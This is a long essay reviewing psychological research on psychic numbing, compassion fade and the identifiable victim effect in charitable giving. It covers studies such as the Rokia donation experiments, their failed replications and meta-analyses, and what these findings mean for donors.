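All three attempts to replicate Study 1 found the opposite effect. People preferred to save 4,500 lives in the larger refugee camp, where they were a smaller proportion of the population. Ziano and colleagues call this psychophysical sensitisation. The reversal is better supported than the original result because the replications had far larger samples than the original's 54 students. The refugee camp scenario is probably the most quoted example of psychophysical numbing, but it is no longer good evidence for it.

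The reversal doesn't show that people value each additional life equally, either. Both programmes save the same number of people, so anyone who counted only lives saved would have had no preference. Favouring the larger camp departs from equal valuation in the other direction, and on a graph of lives lost, the curve would have to get steeper as deaths increase.

The Study 2 result replicated both times, although one effect was less than half the size of the other. Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for numbing in one case and sensitisation in the other: whether people judge programmes singly or together, what they compare them with, their ideology, their knowledge, and a preference for their own country. That preference can't easily explain the reversal alone, since wanting roads and jobs at home should count equally against both camps.

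The wording may matter more. In Study 1, a camp of 250,000 may have sounded like the worse emergency, and so the one that most needed help. In Study 2, every page gave the percentage of the camp's need for clean water that the plane would meet. The plane raised supply from 5% to 50% in one of the small camps, and from 5% to 7% in one of the large ones. Those figures made it obvious that the plane would meet far more of the small camp's need. This is a guess about why the studies differ, but it fits other evidence about the effect of proportions.

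### Why proportions carry weight

Slovic describes an experiment without the large background numbers. Students rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives at risk supported it more strongly than those who read that it would save 150 lives. Support declined when the figure was 95%, 90% or 85%, but even saving 85% of 150 lives, or about 128, received more support than saving 150.

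His explanation is that most people can't tell whether 150 is a lot. They know that saving lives is good, but they can't judge how good from the number alone. A figure of 98% immediately feels excellent because it is close to the highest possible score. *Pseudoinefficacy* similarly argues that people need a reference group to get any feeling from a number, and that a percentage provides one. It adds that proportion is a strong cue to whether help will be effective.

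The same mechanism may account for part of the response to identified victims. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes and concluded that the most important was the high proportion of those at risk who could be saved. Jessica McClure was the only child in the well, so her rescuers saved 100% of the people in danger. A donor who prevents one child's death from malaria, out of several hundred thousand malaria deaths, saves a tiny fraction of 1%, though that child matters just as much.

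People do not seem to endorse this way of judging when they see it spelled out. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 people in Vienna graphs of the straight line, the flattening curve and the falling curve, as plans for distributing food aid in a village. Most chose the straight line and nobody chose the falling curve. The same people then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247. Judging from the test statistic, 24 of the 36 who answered chose to feed the 102. The options differed by only three lives, so this is weak evidence that anyone would sacrifice many people for a better percentage. But it shows that people can accept the principle of equal value and then decide by something else.

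Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that in most circumstances "a life is a life", and that the number of people left unsaved should make no difference. But Dickert and colleagues point out that proportions are a sensible guide when the aim is to preserve a whole group, such as a people facing extinction. Percentages can also be informative in practice, for example if a camp with nearly all the water it needs can stop an outbreak and a camp with 7% cannot. Neither reason applies to the airport equipment, where saving fewer people got more support.

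### When a common problem seems milder

In *The bigger the problem the littler*, Eskreis-Winkler, Troncoso Peres and Fishbach (2025) found that a large number can also change what people believe about each case. Across 15 studies with 2,636 participants, people who learned how common a problem was concluded that each case did less harm. The researchers call this the big problem paradox.

Chicago Booth's *The Big Problem Paradox* describes a study in which people estimated how likely a drunk driver was to cause a fatal accident, then lowered their estimates after learning that 4.2 million people drive drunk each month. Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025) reports similar results from more than 300 Chicago residents, who read about a building that violated a safety code, a restaurant that failed an inspection or an unvaccinated toddler. About 120 people at a pharmaceutical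 conference also lowered their estimates after reading that 75% of patients don't take their medicine as prescribed.

The effect extended to helping. People who read that over nine million American adults have chest pain each year thought a friend with chest pain was in less danger and felt less motivated to get the friend urgent care. When they had to choose between paying for one girl's common operation and another girl's rare one, they preferred to help the girl with the rare condition.

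Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues attribute this to optimism. People who think the world is basically good assume that somebody must have already dealt with any serious, widespread problem. To test this, they described contaminated tap water in a rich suburb and in a poor neighbourhood, where people have less reason to assume it has been fixed. Summaries from the researchers' own universities differ on the result. Kellogg Insight writes that the effect was weaker in the poor neighbourhood, while Chicago Booth writes that participants there no longer thought common contaminants were less harmful. Optimism plays some role in both versions, but if the effect survived in the poor neighbourhood, there are probably other causes too.

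Some of these revisions are reasonable. If people know roughly how many deaths drunk driving causes, then learning that there are more drunk drivers than they thought should lower their estimate of the risk from each one. But this reasoning can't justify all the revisions. In a study about a gene mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer, people's first guesses at a carrier's risk were already too low, and they guessed even lower after learning that over 300,000 American women have the mutation.

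This process differs from psychic numbing because the participants drew a conclusion from the number instead of failing to respond to it. It also applies less directly to deaths than to conditions or behaviour, since nobody could reasonably conclude that dying of malaria is less harmful because it happens to hundreds of thousands of people. A reader might still assume that a disease on that scale already has all the money it needs, but a fundraiser could correct that with facts about funding, without making the reader feel more.

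### A test that measured more than one response

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler compared judgments with brain activity in the same 25 people, all living in Britain. Each participant first played a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 projects, half at home and half abroad, to save people from floods. Spending on a project rose by about £13,800 for every tenfold increase in the number of lives. At home, participants gave an average of £13,175 to save one person, £2,972 per person to save five, and £7.04 per person to save 10,812.

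The total for the largest British project was therefore about £76,000, nearly six times the amount for a single life. The total grew much more slowly than the number of lives, with an exponent of about 0.19, but it did not collapse. The £100,000 limit must have flattened the top of the curve somewhat, but it can't explain the fall in value per life between one life and five, because only two or three people reached the limit at those sizes.

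In the scanner, the same people read 200 headlines based on real events, each giving a number of people at risk, a country and a cause. Two seconds later the word "alive" or "dead" appeared. On other trials they stood to lose credits in a lottery, and activity in several brain regions increased with the number of credits at risk. For British lives, the researchers found no region where activity increased with the number at risk and many where it decreased. For lives abroad, activity in several regions was low for one person, higher for two to 500, and low again above 500. This fits the curve that rises and then collapses, but the researchers chose their test for it after looking at the data, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

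The remaining results suggest that feelings, like spending, can increase with the number of lives. Once participants learned the outcome, the difference between the brain's response to death and to survival grew with the number of victims in three regions that other studies link to feeling for people in pain. When participants rated the headlines afterwards, they also reported more negative feelings about those involving more people. Brain activity may have fallen as the number at risk rose because it is hard to imagine the thoughts of 10,000 people, as the researchers suggest for one region, rather than because participants lacked concern. With 25 participants aged between 20 and 37, the study can't settle which explanation is right. But it shows that spending, reported emotion and brain activity can each change differently with the number of lives.

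### From judgments to feelings

In a footnote, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues distinguish Lifton's psychic numbing, which is a loss of emotion, from their own "more cognitive or perceptual form" of insensitivity. They didn't ask their students what they felt. Slovic's account of the airport experiment doesn't rest on a measure of feeling either. The students in that experiment reported how much they supported the equipment, and he inferred that the percentage had moved them more than the count.

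The roles that researchers assign add to the doubt. A student who plays a government official or the chair of a foundation is asked to decide as an institution would, and may set feelings aside on purpose. The choice is also hypothetical, so it has no consequences for the student or the refugees in the story. Researchers can still learn from such judgments what information people use and which presentations mislead them. That is useful to anyone who writes or reads charity appeals, because donors who respond to percentages could prefer a programme that saves fewer people. But researchers can't tell from these judgments whether a person who gives two programmes the same score was equally moved by both or by neither.

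Asking about emotion directly can give a different curve from asking about value. In an experiment reported in *The Risks We Dread*, people rated their fear of risks that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people. When the victims lived in Germany, the participants' own community, fear rose by 1.4 points between 10 and 100 deaths, then stopped rising. When the victims lived in Egypt, fear was low and did not change reliably with the number of deaths. The authors think the first pattern is specific to people's own communities, and they associate the second with psychophysical numbing.

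Fear of a risk at home includes fear for oneself and one's friends, so it is a poor measure of compassion. To learn whether compassion flattens or collapses as the number of victims grows, researchers have to ask people how much sympathy or distress they feel at different numbers, preferably while they make decisions about real money. Experiments that compare one victim with several come closer to this, but they usually use two or eight victims rather than thousands.

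## Experiments comparing help for one victim and for many

The public sent more than $700,000 to help Jessica McClure when she fell into the well, and donors once gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog from a ship adrift near Hawaii. Such cases suggest that one victim attracts more help than many, but they don't show why. Jessica was a single victim, but she also had a name, a face and days of television coverage. Experimenters have tried to separate the effect of there being only one victim from the effect of the victim being identified. Participants in these experiments could donate money or keep it.

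### A hungry girl and a list of statistics

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports four experiments conducted around a university in Pennsylvania. In each one, people received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and explained how a gift would change her life. Others listed facts, including that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi and that over 11 million Ethiopians needed food immediately. The table shows the average gifts.

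| Study | Condition | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | After a lesson about the bias | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 2 | Lesson says people react "more" to individuals | $1.00 | $1.12 |
| 2 | Lesson says people react "less" to statistics | $1.37 | $1.43 |
| 3 | Letter only | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 4 | After questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 4 | After arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

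Study 1 had 121 participants. Half of them first read a short lesson, with Jessica as its example, which explained that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The researchers wanted to know whether people who understood this inconsistency would correct it, and in which direction. Participants who did not read the lesson gave $1.66 more in response to the letter about Rokia than to the letter with statistics, a gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Those who read it narrowed the gap by giving less to Rokia. Gifts in response to the statistics barely changed, so average giving across the two letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," the researchers write. They add that money for a child like Jessica, though inefficient, may be money that people would not otherwise have given to anyone.

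Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were about to give too much. To test this, the researchers had all 99 participants in Study 2 read a lesson, but half read a version saying that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, but each group had only about 25 people, so the researchers could have missed a small or moderate effect.

Study 3 omitted the lesson. Some of its 159 participants read about Rokia, some read the statistics, and some read both before deciding how much to give. Those who read both gave $1.43 on average, almost a dollar less than those who read only about Rokia. This result suggests that a charity loses money by printing the scale of a famine next to a child's photograph.

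Small and colleagues think sympathy explains these results, but their own measure of feeling gives this little support. In Study 1 they asked participants how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, whether they felt a moral responsibility to help, and how appropriate it was to give. The answers did not differ significantly between conditions, either together or item by item, even though people gave Rokia more than twice as much as they gave in response to the statistics.

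The researchers point out that feelings and gifts were more closely related among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). With around 30 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also suggest that people who read the lesson may still have felt sympathy for Rokia but stopped it from affecting what they gave. That would fit the unchanged ratings, but it doesn't explain why people who hadn't read the lesson reported no more feeling for Rokia than for the millions.

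*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) lists four differences between the letters besides the number of victims. Only Rokia's letter had a photograph and explained what a donation would do. It also told a story and concerned only a child, while the statistical letter listed separate facts and included adults. A participant who just wanted to know how the charity would spend the money had a good reason to prefer Rokia.

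Other experiments better isolate the effect of identifying a victim. In Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (2003), some people read a fundraising appeal for a house saying that the charity had already selected a needy family, and others read that it would select one. People gave more when the family had already been selected, though neither group learned which family it was or any personal details about it. Genevsky, Västfjäll and Slovic, in *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found that people gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to orphans shown in silhouette. These results suggest that identifying a victim can matter, but neither comparison concerns the number of victims.

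### Arithmetic before giving

Study 4 is the most relevant of the four to people who use numbers to decide where to give. Before reading the letter, half of its 165 participants did five calculations, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. The others answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Those who did the calculations gave Rokia about half as much as those who answered questions about feelings. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave in response to the statistics.

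In the first three studies, the lesson or the statistics might have discouraged participants from giving by teaching them something, such as how little $5 can do. A problem about a moving object would not teach them that. If the result is right, calculating anything at all weakens people's response to a person in need. Someone who regularly compares charities on a spreadsheet could therefore become less responsive to individual people. The result is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to feel more about a cost-per-life estimate, because prompting people to consult their feelings did not increase giving to statistical victims.

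No group skipped both tasks, so the study can't establish by itself whether arithmetic lowered the gifts or thinking about feelings raised them. People who had done neither task gave Rokia $2.83 in Study 1 and $2.38 in Study 3, which suggests that arithmetic lowered the gifts. But the interaction between task and type of victim accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gifts, and psychologists have since had a lot of trouble replicating effects in which a brief task changes how people behave in the next one.

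The arithmetic also gave participants no reason to donate, whereas working out that $4,000 can prevent a death gives a person a reason to do so. Someone who has already pledged a tenth of their income doesn't depend on sudden sympathy to decide whether to give. The gifts that fell after the arithmetic were those to an identified girl, while most of the money that effective altruists send to malaria charities is for statistical victims.

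Small and colleagues expect deliberation to increase generosity in some cases. They cite a study in which people decided who deserved subsidised AIDS drugs. When the researchers kept participants busy with another task, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients they blamed for their illness than other patients. Liberals who were free to think helped both groups equally. Small and colleagues suggest that deliberation could also increase generosity towards people in distant countries, because donors feel little immediate sympathy for them but recognise their claim to help after thinking about it.

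### One sick child and eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested the effect of number more cleanly by showing students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem appeals for one sick child or eight. Treatment cost the same in both cases, and either all eight children would be treated or none would, so the proportion saved was also the same. The researchers cut the photographs of single children from the group portrait and used each child equally often, so one especially appealing face could not account for the result.

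In the first study, 247 students said how much they would give. When the story included no personal details, they offered an average of 47 shekels for one child and 44 for eight. When it included ages, names and photographs, they offered 84 shekels for one child and 43 for eight. Identification therefore raised offers for a single child but not for the group.

Kogut and Ritov found the same advantage for a single identified child when students gave their own money, in one experiment in that paper and another in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). Researchers in Sweden then tested whether help starts to fall at the second victim. In *Compassion Fade*, they showed students Rokia, Moussa (a nine-year-old boy), or both children. The table compares gifts to identified children in these experiments. The standard deviations in the last column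 come from the reported test results.

| Comparison | People | Money | Gift to one | Gift to several | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or eight, Israel | 62 | Imagined | 83.90 shekels | 43.48 shekels | 0.6 SD |
| One or eight, Israel | 78 | Real | 6.37 shekels | 3.22 shekels | 0.8 SD |
| One or eight, Israel | 62 | Real | 10.7 shekels | 5.0 shekels | 0.9 SD |
| One or two, Sweden | 208 | Imagined | 37.7 kronor | 26.3 kronor | 0.9 SD |
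| One or two, Sweden | 168 | Real | 24.5 kronor | 21.5 kronor | 0.3 SD |

The Israeli effects are large, but they come from small groups of students at one university. The Swedish effect shrank by about two thirds when participants gave real rather than hypothetical money. The remaining effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

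In another Swedish experiment, researchers showed 107 students one, two and eight children in turn, and carried out one of each student's donation decisions with real money. The students gave an average of 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. This decline is more convincing because the researchers compared donations by the same student, but it is only 14% from one child to eight.

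In another experiment, with imagined money, the researchers described the eight children as a family and showed them in one photograph. Offers rose from 20 kronor to 32, which was about what students offered for a single child. The researchers think the students responded to the family as a single unit. But the students also rated the family's need higher, perhaps because they assumed that parents with eight hungry children were in worse trouble.

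*Compassion Fade* also includes a test with deaths instead of donations, in which 559 students in Oregon chose between two responses to a chemical leak from a train. The riskier plan had an even chance of killing 150 people or nobody, and about half the students chose it. In another version, the better outcome would kill one named engineer. Support for the plan fell to 34%, even though the expected number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. Support was 33% with two named engineers and 40% with three, but that rise was not statistically significant. The authors see a strong aversion to losing one identified person, which may fade as more are added. However, adding the first engineer also removed the chance that nobody would die, which had attracted many students to the plan. The study had no version with one unnamed engineer, so the effect of the name remains unknown.

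### Which feeling falls

In a 78-person experiment by Kogut and Ritov, students who read about one child reported more distress than those who read about eight (averages of 5.66 and 4.92 on a seven-point scale), but not more sympathy and compassion (5.34 and 5.54). Students who were more distressed gave more, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.23), and compassion did not significantly predict how much they gave. The researchers suspect that people give the socially acceptable answer when asked about sympathy, which might hide a real difference.

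The Swedish researchers found a decline in positive feeling instead. Students in the real-money experiment felt slightly better about donating to one child than to two (3.5 against 3.0 on a scale from −1 to 5). In the experiment with one, two and eight children, activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling was highest for one child and much lower for two or eight. Activity in a frowning muscle, which indicates negative feeling, showed no significant trend.

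Both teams conclude that people give less to groups because they feel less, but they disagree on which feeling declines. Distress declined in Israel, while in Sweden pleasure declined and negative feelings stayed level or rose slightly. A smile at a photograph could reflect tenderness towards the child or pleasure at the prospect of helping. The name "compassion fade" is therefore misleading for some of the findings it covers, since donors may give less to a group without feeling less compassion for its members.

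### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis that combined 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. Gifts in Small and colleagues' first study had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so an average effect would have made gifts to Rokia about 20 cents larger than gifts in response to the statistics, instead of $1.66 larger. Hart and colleagues use the meta-analysis's average correlation to judge whether their own samples were large enough.

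The average obscures a difference between single victims and groups that fits Kogut and Ritov's results. Identifying a single victim had a small positive effect (a correlation of 0.10), but the researchers could not distinguish the effect of identifying a group from zero. Even under the conditions most favourable to identification, the effect was rarely much larger than this.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies to allow for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Their estimate of the correlation was 0.002, which would mean less than one extra cent for Rokia. They calculated that the data were about 15 times more likely if identification had no effect than if it had one. Their method averages over several statistical models, some of which assume no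 effect, and this pulls the estimate towards zero. But even without any correction, the largest studies also suggest little or no effect. One with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004.

These analyses of identification don't directly test whether help falls as the number of victims rises, but *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) does, using 41 studies and 13,259 people. People said they would help larger groups less, and they did help them less. They also expected helping a larger group to feel less good and make less difference. They did not feel significantly less empathic concern, which again suggests that compassion may not be what declines.

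This meta-analysis is the best summary of the evidence for compassion fade, but its reliability depends on the quality of the studies it includes. Their samples averaged about 140 people, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect. A meta-analysis of such studies can have the same bias, as the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues shows for research on identification. Large experiments with a plan fixed in advance are a better test.

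### Larger experiments

Hart and colleagues ran two large experiments. In the first, 924 Americans read an appeal about one struggling mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or millions with one mother as an example. The mothers lived in the United States or Kenya. Participants had entered a draw for $50 and said how much of it they would donate if they won. The number of mothers made no significant difference to donations, feelings, willingness to volunteer or support for government help.

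The condition that combined one mother with statistics resembles Small and colleagues' third study, in which adding statistics lowered the average donation to Rokia by almost a dollar. Here the statistics had no significant effect on donations. This is some reassurance for charities and donors who worry that numbers will reduce sympathy for an individual, though the women in these appeals were poor rather than close to starvation.

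For the second experiment, Hart and colleagues adapted Rokia's story and removed the differences they had criticised. The 1,085 participants read almost identical appeals, some about Rokia and others about girls across Kenya. Each text came in three versions, with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Neither the number of girls nor the picture had any significant effect. The researchers also asked the same questions about feelings as Small and colleagues, and again found no significant difference.

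Maier and colleagues attempted a more direct replication of the comparison between Rokia and the statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations (the upper bound of the confidence interval was 0.3%), compared with about 6% in Small and colleagues' first study.

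The atlas also lists a failed replication of Kogut and Ritov's work, in FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*. A team collected the data in 2019 from Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed answers from 1,835 of them, compared with 112 participants in the original study. Each participant read about one sick child or eight, imagined having just earned $5, and said how much of it they would give. The average was about $3 for both one child and eight, whether or not the children's names and photographs were shown. Reported distress and compassion did not depend on the number of children either.

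### Are the replications a fair test?

The participants in that replication gave up no money, and those in Hart and colleagues' experiments only said what they would do if they won. Small and colleagues gave people five one-dollar bills and an envelope, which may have made the decision feel more serious. But imagined money can't be the whole explanation, because the Kogut and Ritov study that the team repeated found the effect with imagined money too, and in Sweden the difference was much larger when the money was imaginary.

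A better objection is that the replication capped gifts at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov let people name any amount. About 36% of participants in one of the replication's conditions offered the full $5, so some who would have given more to a single child couldn't do so. The cap could hide part of a difference in donations, but it can't explain why distress and compassion were also the same for one child and eight, since participants rated those on separate scales.

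Online participants may also pay less attention than students who have a researcher in front of them. Yet the online samples responded to other things, which people who ignored what they read would not have done. In the replication, people offered less for identified Russian children than for identified American ones, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Hart and colleagues' first experiment, people supported government aid much more strongly for American mothers than for Kenyan ones. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025), which also recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, replicated at least four of five earlier findings about charitable choices, including a difference of 1.18 standard deviations between funding several projects and funding one.

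The altered materials are harder to assess. The replication of Kogut and Ritov's study used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs and replaced the Israeli names with American or Russian ones. Hart and colleagues changed the letters deliberately. If an advantage for Rokia disappears once both letters tell a similar story and explain how the money will help, the story and the explanation may have produced that advantage. This would still be useful to a fundraiser, but it wouldn't show that people feel less for many victims than for one.

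Some researchers think the effect depends on who is giving. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found that people with collectivist values, who put more weight on ties between people, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found the effect for environmental causes only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. If the same is true of poverty, committed effective altruists may be among those least prone to the effect. But researchers can easily find such limits by chance when they divide small samples into groups, and if the limits are real, the effect is less general.

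Feldman worked on both failed replications, so they are not fully independent. Hart and colleagues, at another university, reached the same result with different materials. Their experiments were large enough to detect an effect of about 0.11 but could have missed one of 0.05. A small fall in giving is therefore still possible, particularly with real money and a single photographed child. The halving that Kogut and Ritov observed is much less likely to be typical.

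### No fall, but no rise

In the larger experiments, people who read about many victims gave neither less nor more than people who read about one. These failed replications are evidence against compassion fade, but not against scope insensitivity, the failure of donations to rise with the number of victims. An offer of about $3 for eight children is less than 40 cents per child, while a single child gets the whole $3.

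The $5 limit is a problem here as well, because nobody could have offered eight times $3. But most participants could have offered more for eight children than they would have for one, and on average they didn't. Kogut and Ritov's first study had no limit, and offers for unidentified children varied just as little with the number of children. A power function with an exponent close to zero fits these answers, much as it fits the payments to save oiled birds.

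It is less certain that feelings are equally flat. Ratings can miss a rise in feeling, and some psychologists think that people suppress their feelings when a group of victims might overwhelm them. If so, people might react strongly to eight children at first but feel less by the time anyone asks them about it.

If compassion stays level as the number of victims grows, a donor who wants to feel the numbers can learn how many children die of malaria without losing what they feel for one child. If compassion fell instead, learning the figure would weaken their response to each new appeal, which would be a reason to keep it out of sight. Even a level response doesn't help the donor rank options by how many lives they save, because eight children move them no more than one does.

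Small and colleagues took their arithmetic task from Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, who studied how people value different quantities of the same thing. As Kogut and Ritov describe that research, people who relied on feeling noticed whether something was present but were largely insensitive to how much of it there was, while people who relied on calculation valued it almost in proportion to the amount. The task that halved the gifts to Rokia may therefore leave people better able to choose between a programme that saves one child and one that saves eight.

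## Why feeling falls, and attempts to raise it

In the larger experiments, people responded about equally to one victim and to eight, so feeling may fall less than psychologists once thought. A level response is still puzzling, because people expect to feel worse when more people suffer. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for why they often don't, and each suggests a different remedy.

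### Four explanations

Slovic argues that feeling depends on a clear mental image. One person has a face and a story that hold our attention, while a crowd is hard to picture. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) compares this view of emotion to hearing, which picks up only a certain range of frequencies. If large groups never stir much feeling in anyone, expecting a request for money should not change how much people feel.

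Another explanation is that a bare number, like the 150 lives in Slovic's airport experiment, means little without something to compare it with. This would explain why feeling stays level as the number grows, but not why it falls. If the explanation is right, people should become sensitive to the number as soon as they see a second one beside it.

People may also stop themselves from feeling strongly about a large group because they expect the feeling to overwhelm them or cost them money. If so, compassion fade should appear only in people who have a reason to avoid the feeling and the skill to do so.

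The remaining explanation is a sense of futility. Feeding one child out of 20,000 can seem too small to matter, even though the food does that child as much good as it would if no one else were hungry. If futility is the cause, people should respond more strongly once they believe their help matters.

| Explanation | Response to a large group | What should strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Weak, whether or not anyone asks for money | A clearer picture of the victims |
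| Comparison | Level | A second number beside the first |
| Damping | Weak in people who expect a cost and can control their feelings | Removing the cost, or encouraging people to feel |
| Futility | Weak when many victims will go without help | Belief that one's help matters |

More than one of these explanations could be true. A donor may have only a blurred picture of 20,000 hungry children and also think that $10 is useless against such a problem. Damping is closest to what Lifton described in Hiroshima. If it is the main cause, someone who reads a death toll without emotion is more like a Hiroshima survivor than Slovic supposed, and might recover the feeling by no longer resisting it.

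### Evidence that people hold feelings down

Cameron and Payne ran three experiments to test whether people damp their feelings for groups or never feel much for them in the first place. They first checked that people expect helping eight victims to be more expensive than helping one. Sixty-one students at the University of North Carolina read about the war in Darfur and saw photographs of either one child or eight, with names and ages. Their average rating of the cost of helping, on a seven-point scale, was 3.31 for one child and 4.47 for eight.

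In the first experiment, 120 students saw the same material. Half expected to report their feelings and then say how much they would donate, while the others expected only to report their feelings. Among students who expected no donation request, those who saw eight children reported more compassion than those who saw one, by about half a standard deviation. Among those who expected a request, compassion was slightly lower for eight children than for one, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). So the experiment is better evidence that expecting a request can remove a rise in compassion than that it causes a fall.

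The students also rated how distant they felt from the children, who was responsible for helping, and whether a donation would do any good. None of these ratings varied significantly with the number of children or the request. That counts against futility as an explanation, though with about 30 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

In the second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. All expected to be asked for money. They also answered a questionnaire on how well they manage their emotions when upset. Students who managed their emotions well felt less upset when they saw more children (p = 0.001). The number of children made no significant difference among students who had trouble managing their emotions.

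Cameron and Payne found no early peak in the slider ratings, as there should have been if people reacted strongly to a group and then pulled back. Among the skilled students, distress about one child kept growing over the minute, while distress about several stayed fairly low. The researchers conclude that people prevent the feeling from developing. But a feeling prevented from the start would produce the same slider ratings as one that never arises, so their evidence for prevention is the difference between the skilled and unskilled students.

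The third experiment, with 112 students, tried to produce damping directly. The researchers told some students to think about the material with detachment, so that they felt nothing at all, and told the others to let themselves feel whatever came. The students told to be detached became more upset over time about one child but not about eight. In the other group, distress grew at a similar rate for one child and for eight. But when the researchers tested the eight-child group alone, the instructions made no significant difference to feelings (p = 0.32).

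When Cameron and Payne pooled the three experiments, they found that in the conditions where they expected damping, feeling was 0.79 standard deviations stronger for one victim than for eight. They found no significant difference in the other conditions. This pattern fits their prediction, but it comes from small groups of students at one university, and several of the key results only just reached statistical significance.

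### The 2022 retest

Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 Americans, nearly ten times the original number. They used the same text, photographs and compassion scale. This time people reported more compassion for eight children than for one, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not they expected to be asked for money. They also felt worse after seeing eight. The interaction between the number of children and the request, the original study's main evidence for damping, was not statistically significant (p = 0.91).

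The number of children had less effect on giving. About half the participants said they would donate some of an imaginary $25, and neither that share nor the average amount differed significantly between one child and eight.

The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, whose account Cameron and Payne had challenged. But the result fits neither account well. If groups stir less feeling than individuals, eight children should not have produced more compassion than one. And if people suppress their feelings to save money, a request for money should have reduced the difference.

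Hagman and colleagues point out a weakness in their retest. About 59% of participants who read nothing about a donation still expected to be asked for one, compared with 67% of those who had read that a request was coming. With a difference this small, the retest could have missed a real effect of expecting a request. They therefore also compared people who said they had expected a request with people who said they hadn't. The number of children had much the same effect in both groups, and those who expected a request reported slightly more compassion. This comparison is only correlational, and people who already care may be quicker to think about donating.

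Skill at managing emotions did not change the effect of the number of victims either, in an analysis that seems to cover about 440 of the participants. Those who managed their emotions well reported more compassion overall. In Cameron and Payne's second experiment, people with this skill also tended to report more distress.

The retest didn't include the experiment in which Cameron and Payne told students to feel or not to feel. Some people probably turn away from suffering they expect to burden them, but there is now little evidence that this explains how people usually respond to one victim and to eight.

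### Images, futility and Rokia again

In *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) compared how mental images and a sense of futility affect giving. They proposed that identifying a victim gives donors a clearer image, which increases sympathy and so giving. A large number of victims would make a gift seem less useful, so people would expect less regret if they kept their money.

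In their first study, 168 people in Bonn imagined giving to one or five hungry African children from a group of 100 in the same position. Participants who saw names and photographs rated their mental image as more coherent than the others did (3.71 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale). People with more coherent images felt somewhat more sympathy, and people with more sympathy offered more. But the number of children had no detectable effect on how useful a gift seemed, on regret or on the amount offered.

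In the second study, researchers paid 168 people in Oregon $14 each and invited them to give part of it to Rokia, the girl from the earlier experiments, or to an unidentified child. Half also read that the child was one of 20,000 needy children in the region. They rated a gift slightly less useful than the others did (2.59 against 3.04 on a seven-point scale), though the difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People who thought a gift less useful expected less regret and gave less. The indirect effect of the statistic on giving was just distinguishable from zero.

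The statistic did not significantly reduce donations overall. People gave Rokia $2.76 on average when they read only about her and $2.71 when they also read about the 20,000. Their sympathy for her was nearly the same, at 5.39 and 5.33 out of seven. In the experiment by Small and colleagues, a similar addition had reduced the average donation to Rokia by almost a dollar. A donor who learns the size of a problem may worry that a gift is too small to matter, but doesn't seem to lose sympathy for the child.

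The evidence for images is also mixed. Identification made the image clearer in both studies, but in Oregon it did not increase gifts, and the path from image through sympathy to giving was not significant. The researchers measured images, feelings and donations in the same session, so they can't show which came first. Someone who has decided to give may then report a clearer image and more regret at the thought of refusing.

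### Putting numbers side by side

If people fail to respond to a number because they have nothing to compare it with, showing them the options together (joint evaluation) should help. It can greatly change choices. In Israel, most people who compared the options chose seven sick children over one, and most students judging medical grants ranked treatments by lives saved once they saw them in one list.

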